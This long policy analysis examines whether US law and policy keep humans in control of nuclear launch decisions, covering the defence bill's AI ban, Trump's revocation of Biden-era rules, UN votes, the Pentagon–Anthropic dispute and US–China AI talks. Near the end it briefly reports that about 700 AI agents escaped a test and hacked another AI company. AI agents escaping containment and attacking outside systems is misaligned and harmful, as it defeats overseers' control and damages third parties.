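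The main disputes on the Legal 500's list concern total spending, Iran, shipbuilding, weapons purchases and the renaming of the Defense Department, not the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. Negotiators may accept the ban, or they may just not have treated it as important. By comparison, both chambers' bills contain right-to-repair provisions, yet in late November Rogers doubted that major reforms would reach the final text, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports. Industry groups had lobbied against the repair amendment. The nuclear ban would cost contractors very little, so it probably faces less resistance, but it is in a weaker position because only one chamber's bill appears to include it.

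The NDAA's timetable is also tied to a dispute over government spending. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, said that the NDAA and the defence spending bill would "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the spending talks in late November as deadlocked. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate's spending committee, wanted to postpone spending decisions until her party took control of Congress in January.

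Negotiators were still working on the defence bill on 28 November, when Huber (2026) urged Congress, in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal*, to examine the strategy behind it. No compromise text seems to have appeared by the start of December. According to the Legal 500 article, enactment was still likely, after negotiators removed or changed partisan House provisions. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was less sure that Trump would sign the result. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act, and Congress overrode him.

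If the bill fails before the new Congress meets in January, the nuclear ban in it fails too, and the ban's sponsors must introduce it again. Iran and the budget would be the cause, so the failure would be almost no evidence of how members feel about AI and nuclear launch.

### The case against writing the rule into law

The best-supported objection is that the rule is redundant, as the sponsors of the 2023 bill partly acknowledged. A law that repeats existing policy takes legislative time and can give the impression that Congress has dealt with a danger when it has changed nothing.

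Supporters have two good replies. The first is that officials can change a policy without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026, Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly and gave it 90 days to update directive 3000.09. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly's provision would in effect override any revision that removed people from decisions to use force. Trump's order shows how quickly a president can reopen a policy that members of Congress had treated as settled, though it is no evidence that he wants AI to launch nuclear weapons.

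The second reply is that such a rule could influence other countries. Kai Bird, a biographer of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, endorsed Markey's 2023 proposal as a "powerful signal to the world", Fox News reported. In their September letter, Lieu and Markey cited section 1638 to argue that Trump could ask Xi to accept a principle that the United States already follows. The letter puts "human-in-the-loop" in quotation marks, although negotiators had removed those words from the section before it passed. A Chinese official who read the statute might notice that its commitment is weaker than the one described in the letter.

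Another objection is that a ban could limit a president's options during an attack. If he feared that missiles would kill him and everyone who could lawfully replace him, he might want to leave a computer standing instructions to retaliate. An enemy who knew such instructions were illegal might be more tempted to try a surprise strike.

But a ban would leave him other ways to deal with that danger. In the 1950s Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him, and a rule against machine decisions would not stop a president from doing the same today. Missile submarines at sea would also probably survive a first strike, so retaliation doesn't have to happen within minutes. The president would lose the option of retaliation that no person has approved at the time.

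The objection is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about redundancy. A rule that only repeats current policy restricts only a president who wants to abandon that policy, which is what putting the rule into law is meant to prevent.

A few strategists have openly defended automated retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online journal War on the Rocks in 2019 that America needed a "dead hand", the nickname of a Soviet system designed to ensure retaliation if the leadership died. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance. The problem they raised is real, because a deterrent is much weaker if an enemy can strike before the president can respond.

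The main problem with Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an automated launch system is false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more than five missiles. An automated system might handle that case correctly, but its designers would have to foresee every error of this kind, with almost no data from real nuclear attacks to test against. Lowther and McGiffin would accept some risk of an accidental war to make a deliberate one less likely, which looks like a bad trade for countries with submarines that can survive an attack.

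### Is the consensus cheap?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the agreement in Congress means little, because members support the ban for stopping the Pentagon from doing something it doesn't want to do. A senator would upset no general, contractor or voter by saying that a machine should not be allowed to start a nuclear war. A public poll on the same question would probably get a similar answer and show equally little about what people would give up for human control.

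If the sceptic is right, support should fall as a rule begins to restrict what the military wants, and the record mostly fits this. The head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was describing their use in analysing large streams of data, which a ban on AI launch decisions would not restrict. Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting could have restricted some of the command's software, and the Senate committee left it out.

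That omission is suggestive but not conclusive, because the committee didn't publish its reasons. Gillibrand introduced her bill only about a week before the committee finished its work, and Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, had his own bill to promote. Some members may also have doubted that the Constitution lets Congress tell a president how to choose targets.

Stronger forms of human control would also slow decisions. At a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", arguing that people often lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards. The witnesses were discussing military targeting in general, but their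 worry applies to a president with a few minutes to decide. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) compares their testimony with a Pentagon strategy that lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its goals. Giving people enough time to check the software would work against that goal, while merely requiring a person to approve the final launch barely affects it.

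Republicans have also split over an AI safety measure that would impose costs outside the military. In September 2026, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to build in an emergency off switch. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One senator can block such a request, so the episode doesn't show how many Republicans oppose the bill. But Paul's objection was to the bill's reach into ordinary commerce, which doesn't apply to a ban on AI control of nuclear launch.

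The Senate committee's wider framework is the best evidence against the sceptic. Its testing and record-keeping duties would require the Pentagon to spend money and time, and Republicans accepted them along with the nuclear ban. They may have found the duties easier to accept because the framework otherwise favours military AI. The administration's budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would have to check the systems, so the duties could be lighter in practice than as written.

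The sceptic's theory also explains why the 2023 ban never left committee even though nearly everyone appeared to agree with it. Members give up little by supporting the ban, which accounts for the lack of opposition but also means that few have a reason to push for it. The clause has advanced when a handful of Democrats worked for it and Republicans saw no reason to stop them. A recorded vote on the targeting ban would be a much better test of how far the agreement extends, because members would have to choose between human control and a tool that the military might want.

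## Has the nuclear commitment survived the change from Biden to Trump?

The commitment has survived as stated policy. Officials in Trump's second administration have repeated it in at least two formal documents, in wording about as broad as Biden's. But in June 2026 Trump revoked Biden-era rules that had turned the promise into a ban binding federal agencies. It is also not clear that Trump and Xi have ever renewed the pledge from Lima.

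Reaffirming a policy is stronger evidence of a new administration's support than merely not repealing it. Somebody has to draft the reaffirmation and get it approved, so the administration has at least looked at the policy. An unrepealed policy may survive only because nobody has thought about it, so its survival is little evidence of what officials would do if it became inconvenient.

| Commitment under Biden | Status under Trump |
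| --- | --- |
| Joint promise with Britain and France, August 2022 | Reaffirmed in October 2025 |
| "Human in the loop" sentence, Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Sentence reaffirmed in 2026; the Pentagon prefers the 2018 review |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | No known withdrawal; the final text had no nuclear clause |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised January 2023 | Trump ordered a new version by September 2026 |
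| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Revoked and replaced in June 2026 |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | No known withdrawal; no confirmed repetition by Trump and Xi |

### What Biden left behind

The United States first made the commitment jointly with Britain and France, in a paper submitted in August 2022 to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the three countries' commitment to human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

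Two months later the Pentagon put an American version into the Nuclear Posture Review: "In all cases, the United States will maintain a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association traces the phrase's meaning to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a person must select the target and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" supervises the machine and can stop it, but doesn't have to approve what it does.

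*AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, praises the posture review's sentence on human control as a first step but warns that such commitments depend on time and circumstance. A posture review states one administration's policy, and the next administration can ignore it without announcing anything.

Biden's officials tried to extend the promise to more countries and to strengthen it at home. The effort abroad went badly at first. The first version of the State Department's political declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, asked governments that joined to keep human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. The final version that November left this out, so the declaration has little bearing on nuclear launch, whatever Trump does with it.

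At home, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. An accompanying framework's list of prohibited AI uses included removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The wording was nearly the same as in the posture review, but officials buying or building software had to follow the framework's prohibition.

### What the two presidents affirmed in Lima

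China resisted the commitment for most of 2024. In May, State Department official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French declarations, according to The Japan Times (2024). In September, a summit in South Korea produced a document on military AI that repeated the language about informing and executing nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the United States endorsed the document but China did not sign it. It adds that the White House had earlier disclosed that China had refused to reserve nuclear decisions for humans.

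Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also thought their countries should develop military AI in general "in a prudent and responsible manner." Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point.

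The Lima wording is much narrower than the American promise because it covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform or carry out that decision. A country could let software rate an incoming attack, draft the response and transmit the order without contradicting it. The narrower wording may be why Xi accepted in November what his government had declined in September, though China may also have preferred a statement between two leaders to a document from a summit hosted by an American ally.

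Christopher Ford, a State Department official in Trump's first term, thinks the Lima statement addressed "low-hanging fruit." In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, he argues that fully autonomous nuclear systems are unlikely because leaders would hardly want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. He is probably right about the content, but the months of Chinese reluctance suggest that getting Beijing to say it was harder than he implies. His criticism also matters for whether the commitment lasts, because a Republican who finds a pledge too easy has no particular reason to want it withdrawn.

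### What Trump's officials have said

The earliest evidence of continuity is from 2025, after Trump had returned to office, when General Cotton repeated the posture review's promise almost word for word in testimony to Congress. This is fairly weak evidence, because Cotton had led Strategic Command under Biden and may have kept his old text.

A statement by a Trump administration diplomat in October 2025 would be better evidence. *Nuclear command and control*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that the acting American representative to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, wanted to make the commitment "very clear" and repeated both the "human in the loop" promise and the one made with Britain and France. The article warrants some caution because it also wrongly claims that Congress enacted the same language in section 1638.

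An official document from the same month supports the second half of that quotation. In the *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered at the United Nations on 31 October on behalf of all three countries, they "reiterate our long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement for the actions critical to nuclear decisions. The Trump administration thus endorsed Biden's 2022 wording, including the word "informing".

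The Trump administration reaffirmed the commitment most clearly in its national report to the NPT review conference in spring 2026. The Arms Control Association quotes the report's promise that a person will always stay "in the loop" for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The association dates the report to May, but the United States (2026) told the conference on 1 May that the report was already out.

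The new sentence drops the phrase "all actions critical to", which a lawyer could read as making the rule stricter or looser. Officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it too minor to be "critical", but they could now argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The drafters may also have just been shortening a clumsy sentence. They kept the demanding requirement that a person take part both in informing the president and in carrying out his order.

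The administration has not emphasised the promise. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary who spoke on 1 May, did not mention AI. He described American proposals to the other four recognised nuclear powers on transparency and risk reduction, and criticised China and Russia at length.

The posture review that first contained the promise has meanwhile lost its standing. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a formal review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. He was referring to the 2018 review, which predates the "in the loop" sentence and so does not contain the promise. The promise now depends on officials repeating it elsewhere, which they did within about two months of his testimony.

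The Trump administration will soon have another chance to repeat or drop the human-control commitment. By August the Pentagon was conducting a Nuclear Strategy Review and planned to revise the guidance on how the United States would use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) describes a shift towards tactical weapons and limited strikes. Planners would have more use for decision-support software if they had to prepare more small options and compare them during a fast-moving conflict. Much of the revised guidance may be classified, so if it leaves out the commitment, outsiders might not find out for years.

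### What Trump revoked

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." The framework containing the nuclear prohibition was written to carry out Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance.

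The Trump administration does not seem to have replaced Biden's memorandum because of its nuclear ban. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the memorandum outdated and says it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates." Critics of the change also focused on issues other than nuclear weapons. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects that Trump removed a document that stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy, and gave agencies little guidance on how to protect them. The nuclear ban was one line in a long framework that the administration disliked for other reasons, and it may have been dropped with the rest without anyone deciding to remove it.

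The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but two of its definitions bear on human control. It defines the chain of command, which it promises to safeguard, as a "succession of individuals", which would be an odd description of a chain that included a machine. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which the Pentagon calls having a human on the loop. The general standard for military AI is therefore weaker than the promise the administration made about nuclear weapons a few weeks earlier.

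Trump also ordered new rules that could restore the ban. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues." Nuclear command and control would be an obvious subject for the annex. A secret ban would bind the people who build the systems as effectively as a public one, but it would not reassure China, and members of Congress without access to it could not tell whether it had changed.

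Trump's officials made their clearest public promises before he signed the June memorandum. Those promises show that the administration held the policy in the spring, and nothing in the memorandum's public text contradicts it. But they don't show that anyone considered the nuclear ban when Trump revoked the document it depended on. A sentence in the new public policy forbidding agencies to remove the human in the loop would easily settle the matter.

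### What a new Directive 3000.09 would change

The same memorandum orders an update to Directive 3000.09 and a review every year after that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating." He cited what the technology can now do, what adversaries could do with it, and what the military learned in Iran, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, had a different concern. She pointed out that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace not foreseen when the directive was written.

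Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth within days of the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was particularly concerned about the compressed schedule.

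The directive was never the main source of the nuclear commitment, so the danger to nuclear policy is smaller than these exchanges might suggest. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It defines autonomous weapons and requires most proposals for them to go through a demanding review by senior officials. The 2023 version kept the loosely defined standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment."

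A looser directive could still weaken nuclear safeguards indirectly, because other rules borrow its definitions, as Markey's 2023 bill did. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that these definitions have also shaped the wider debate on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon narrowed the definition of an autonomous weapon, fewer systems would need the senior review. The yearly reviews would also give an official who wanted to remove a restriction a new chance every year. The Senate's pending defence bill would make parts of the directive harder to remove by putting them into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

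### Why the United States voted no at the United Nations

In late 2025 the United States voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which Mexico had proposed. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records a committee vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly approved the resolution on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

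According to the United Nations' summary, the General Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over their command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites the Lima statement in support. The Trump administration therefore voted against a text that cited a commitment the United States had already made.

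The administration's stated reason, in the joint explanation with Britain and France, was that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The next sentence restated the three countries' own commitment to human control. The separate US *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the nuclear resolutions added nothing about this resolution and referred readers to the joint statement.

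A second reason comes from a vote on a different resolution, about military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote* on that text, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", though it welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the nuclear vote as consistent with this outlook. That interpretation seems right, but American diplomats did not give this reason for the nuclear vote.

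The scope of the demand may also have mattered. The Assembly asked for human control over whole systems, while the American promise applies to decisions and the actions that lead to them. Much of early warning has been automatic for decades, and a government might not want to argue every year about whether a radar that classifies missiles on its own is under human control. This explanation is limited, because the American promise already covers actions that inform the president, so the two texts overlap a good deal.

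The nuclear vote is poor evidence that Trump has abandoned Biden's policy. France also voted no, and no state with nuclear weapons, including China, voted yes. A Biden administration might well have joined its allies in opposing the text. The vote on military AI in general shows a clearer break from Biden. The United States supported a similar resolution under him in 2024, but in 2025 it was one of only five countries to vote against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi.

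This administration has consistently been willing to say that it keeps a human in the loop, but not to accept a UN text calling for this. That makes American diplomacy harder, because Chinese officials can point to the UN vote when Washington asks for firmer commitments.

### Did the dispute with Anthropic touch nuclear decisions?

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic touched on nuclear defence but, as far as public accounts show, not on the decision to launch. It began in January 2026, when Hegseth issued an AI strategy requiring "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its limits on the military's use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it planned neither, but that a supplier should not be the one to decide. By the end of February the talks had collapsed, and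 Hegseth had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had pressed Anthropic on whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested calling the company to work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to allow missile defence. Neither side proposed that Claude should launch a missile.

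The quarrel still removed a possible safeguard. A contract that bars fully autonomous weapons would also bar a model from launching a nuclear weapon by itself, whatever the Pentagon's policy at the time. In the June memorandum, Trump went further and told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency grants a waiver of up to a year.

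There is a reasonable case for contracts that allow any lawful use. A nuclear force that a software company could switch off would be a poor deterrent, and voters did not elect the company. But under such contracts the limits have to come from the law, and section 1638, the only statute on AI and nuclear launch, does not prohibit anything.

### Have Trump and Xi repeated the pledge?

Trump and Xi do not seem to have jointly affirmed the commitment before the autumn of 2026. The Arms Control Association's list of national commitments, last reviewed in July, includes the Lima statement but no joint statement by Trump and Xi. In September, Lieu and Markey were still asking Trump to seek the commitment from Xi, which suggests he did not yet have it.

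That evidence ends before the two governments agreed on an incident channel later in September, so it can't rule out that the Lima pledge was repeated later. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin restated that a nuclear war cannot be won, but that statement is not about who or what decides to launch, so it would not by itself renew the pledge.

China has independently published something close to the pledge. The government wrote in a November 2025 white paper on arms control that it was essential for "human beings [to] take the ultimate responsibility" and for relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. The Arms Control Association lists this among China's nuclear commitments, although the quoted sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. A commander can also bear responsibility for a machine's action that he or she didn't approve.

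The American commitment hardly depends on the Lima statement any more, because the Trump administration has made a broader promise of its own. The Lima statement is still China's most specific commitment on the association's list, and Xi made it to Biden two months before Biden left office. Trump could ask Xi to repeat it without offering anything new in return. It would be more useful to ask Xi to add the words "informing and executing", which the United States already accepts and China has not.

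## What has happened to US–China talks on frontier AI since 2024?

The United States and China are known to have held only one formal meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump revived the idea of talks in 2026 and discussed it with Xi at three summits. By late November, the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and some "joint guardrails", but neither government had published rules for any of them. Talks are harder to sustain than a nuclear pledge, which officials can simply repeat, because both governments have to agree on a date, send delegations and have something to discuss.

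### Geneva and the missing second round

Fudan University traces the talks to the summit that Biden and Xi held in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the leaders of the American side were the National Security Council staff's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The foreign ministry department that handles North America led for China.

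The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. China Daily, a state newspaper, quoted an analyst who thought the talks could prevent misjudgements but said that American "suppression and containment" made them harder. The newspaper pointed to a bill that House members of both parties had unveiled on 8 May to restrict exports of American AI systems.

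The two sides announced no agreement in Geneva, and the make-up of the delegations may have been part of the problem. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say that because the Geneva meeting stalled, they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and China's press release indicated that a second round of AI talks would take place, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). That round never happened, probably in part because the US election was only ten weeks away. Biden and Xi did reach the Lima statement that November. Asia Society, writing before the 2026 talks had produced anything, called it the only concrete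 AI understanding between the two countries.

Asia Society finds that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's position survived the change to the Trump administration, and attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. Both Americans who led the channel held posts that a new president could refill or abolish. Their Chinese counterparts belonged to a permanent department, so China could have resumed the talks with much the same people.

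### The gap in 2025

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance began the Trump administration's effort to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios (2026) put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has become the administration's main voice against international control of AI.

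Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn for the first time in six years, according to Caixin Global (2025). They agreed to cooperate on trade and energy and to stay in regular contact. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the result as an economic deal, with China's commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earth exports and its retaliation against American chipmakers.

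The gap doesn't prove that Trump opposed AI talks, since the two countries had spent much of the year in a trade war and he had little reason to start a harder conversation before settling it. But nobody in Washington seems to have thought Biden's channel was worth keeping open in the meantime.

In February 2026, the administration was still promoting the "rejection of global governance" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Three months later, Trump agreed to talk to China. The two positions are compatible if talks between two governments don't count as global governance, a distinction Trump's officials have drawn ever since.

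### Beijing, May 2026

The Beijing summit took place on 13–15 May amid hostility between the two countries. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes new US sanctions on Chinese firms that had supplied satellite imagery to Iran, and a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to announce the AI talks. He ranked discussions of "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to talks between the two governments, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

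Their descriptions differed in emphasis. "Protocols" suggests a limited set of procedures, such as how to report an accident. Guo spoke of improving the "governance" of AI for the common welfare of the international community, a much broader goal that Kratsios had been arguing against. According to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, which was their most obvious common ground. Neither description committed anyone to limits on development.

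### The slow summer

In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September. The other participants, the agenda and the location were still undecided. Five Chinese bodies, including the planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the foreign ministry, did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* a plan for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI.

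The talks do not seem to have happened before the leaders met again. A week before the Washington summit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that a separate dialogue meeting now looked "entirely unlikely". Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

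Trump's public statements made the talks harder. He accused China of stirring up American opposition to data centres, called fears about AI a hoax and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of fearmongering and "vicious competition". Brookings (2026) also described a widening divide between the two countries outside their bilateral talks, at that summer's AI summits.

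Both governments meanwhile had more reason to talk. In July about 700 AI agents at the American company OpenAI escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing was watching such incidents closely and that Xi had named loss of control as a risk in a July speech. In Washington, parts of the administration had become worried enough about frontier models to support a loose federal framework for releasing them.

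Trump agreed to talks two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain his decision. It may explain why the September negotiations focused on incidents.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. He focused on creating a communications channel, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security.

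At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and said AI should stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In China's account, reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump that they could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent "misuse and abuse".

Late the next evening the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included two on AI. The governments had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described both in nearly the same terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

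The word "next" is a little odd, since the dialogue was supposedly new. Both governments may have counted Bessent's weekend talks, or the presidents' conversation, as the first exchange. If so, they had replaced the planned meeting of AI specialists with a discussion among people who also had to settle tariffs and farm exports.

The main visible difference between the two accounts was the dialogue's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese ministry called it the China–US AI Dialogue. In November, Trump said that Xi liked his term, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But in the Chinese account of their meeting that week, Xi still spoke of artificial intelligence.

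This would matter only if officials took the words literally. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems that outdo people at every kind of mental work, and few would say that any current system qualifies. A channel for "SI incidents" in that sense would go unused. Trump uses the phrase for AI in general, so in practice the two names cover the same systems. A written agreement in two languages would still need a definition, if only to keep a later official from reopening the question.

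Kratsios immediately set a limit on the talks, writing that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He was objecting to international authority over AI, which the September agreement did not include.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest statement of what the administration wanted on 10 November, in remarks for the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to:

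- guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems";
- exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release;
- exchange best practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

He also mentioned the direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. The list covers testing and alerts, and "shared risks" could include misuse by terrorists. It includes no cap on computing power or ban on any kind of system. Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

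On 16 November, in the weeks before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met anyway, on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, although their departments had helped draft the latest chip curbs. Three versions then emerged of what Trump and Xi had decided on AI.

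China's account of the meeting between Xi and Trump was the most general. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, and Xi wanted them to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the official news agency. Xi had said much the same in September.

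Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". An NPR report carried by WGCU calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump gave no details or date. When NBC asked what the minimum safeguards would be, he replied that he and Xi hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

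Bessent gave the most specific account. He told the business channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies still had to keep their lead.

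Bessent's version would go further than the Lima statement because it covers major military operations in conventional war as well as nuclear launches, which surely count as major. But "major" leaves out an unknown number of smaller strikes, and a human can be "involved" without deciding anything.

The understanding also does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remarks contain only the general point about human control, so the specific military promise is known only from an American official's account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

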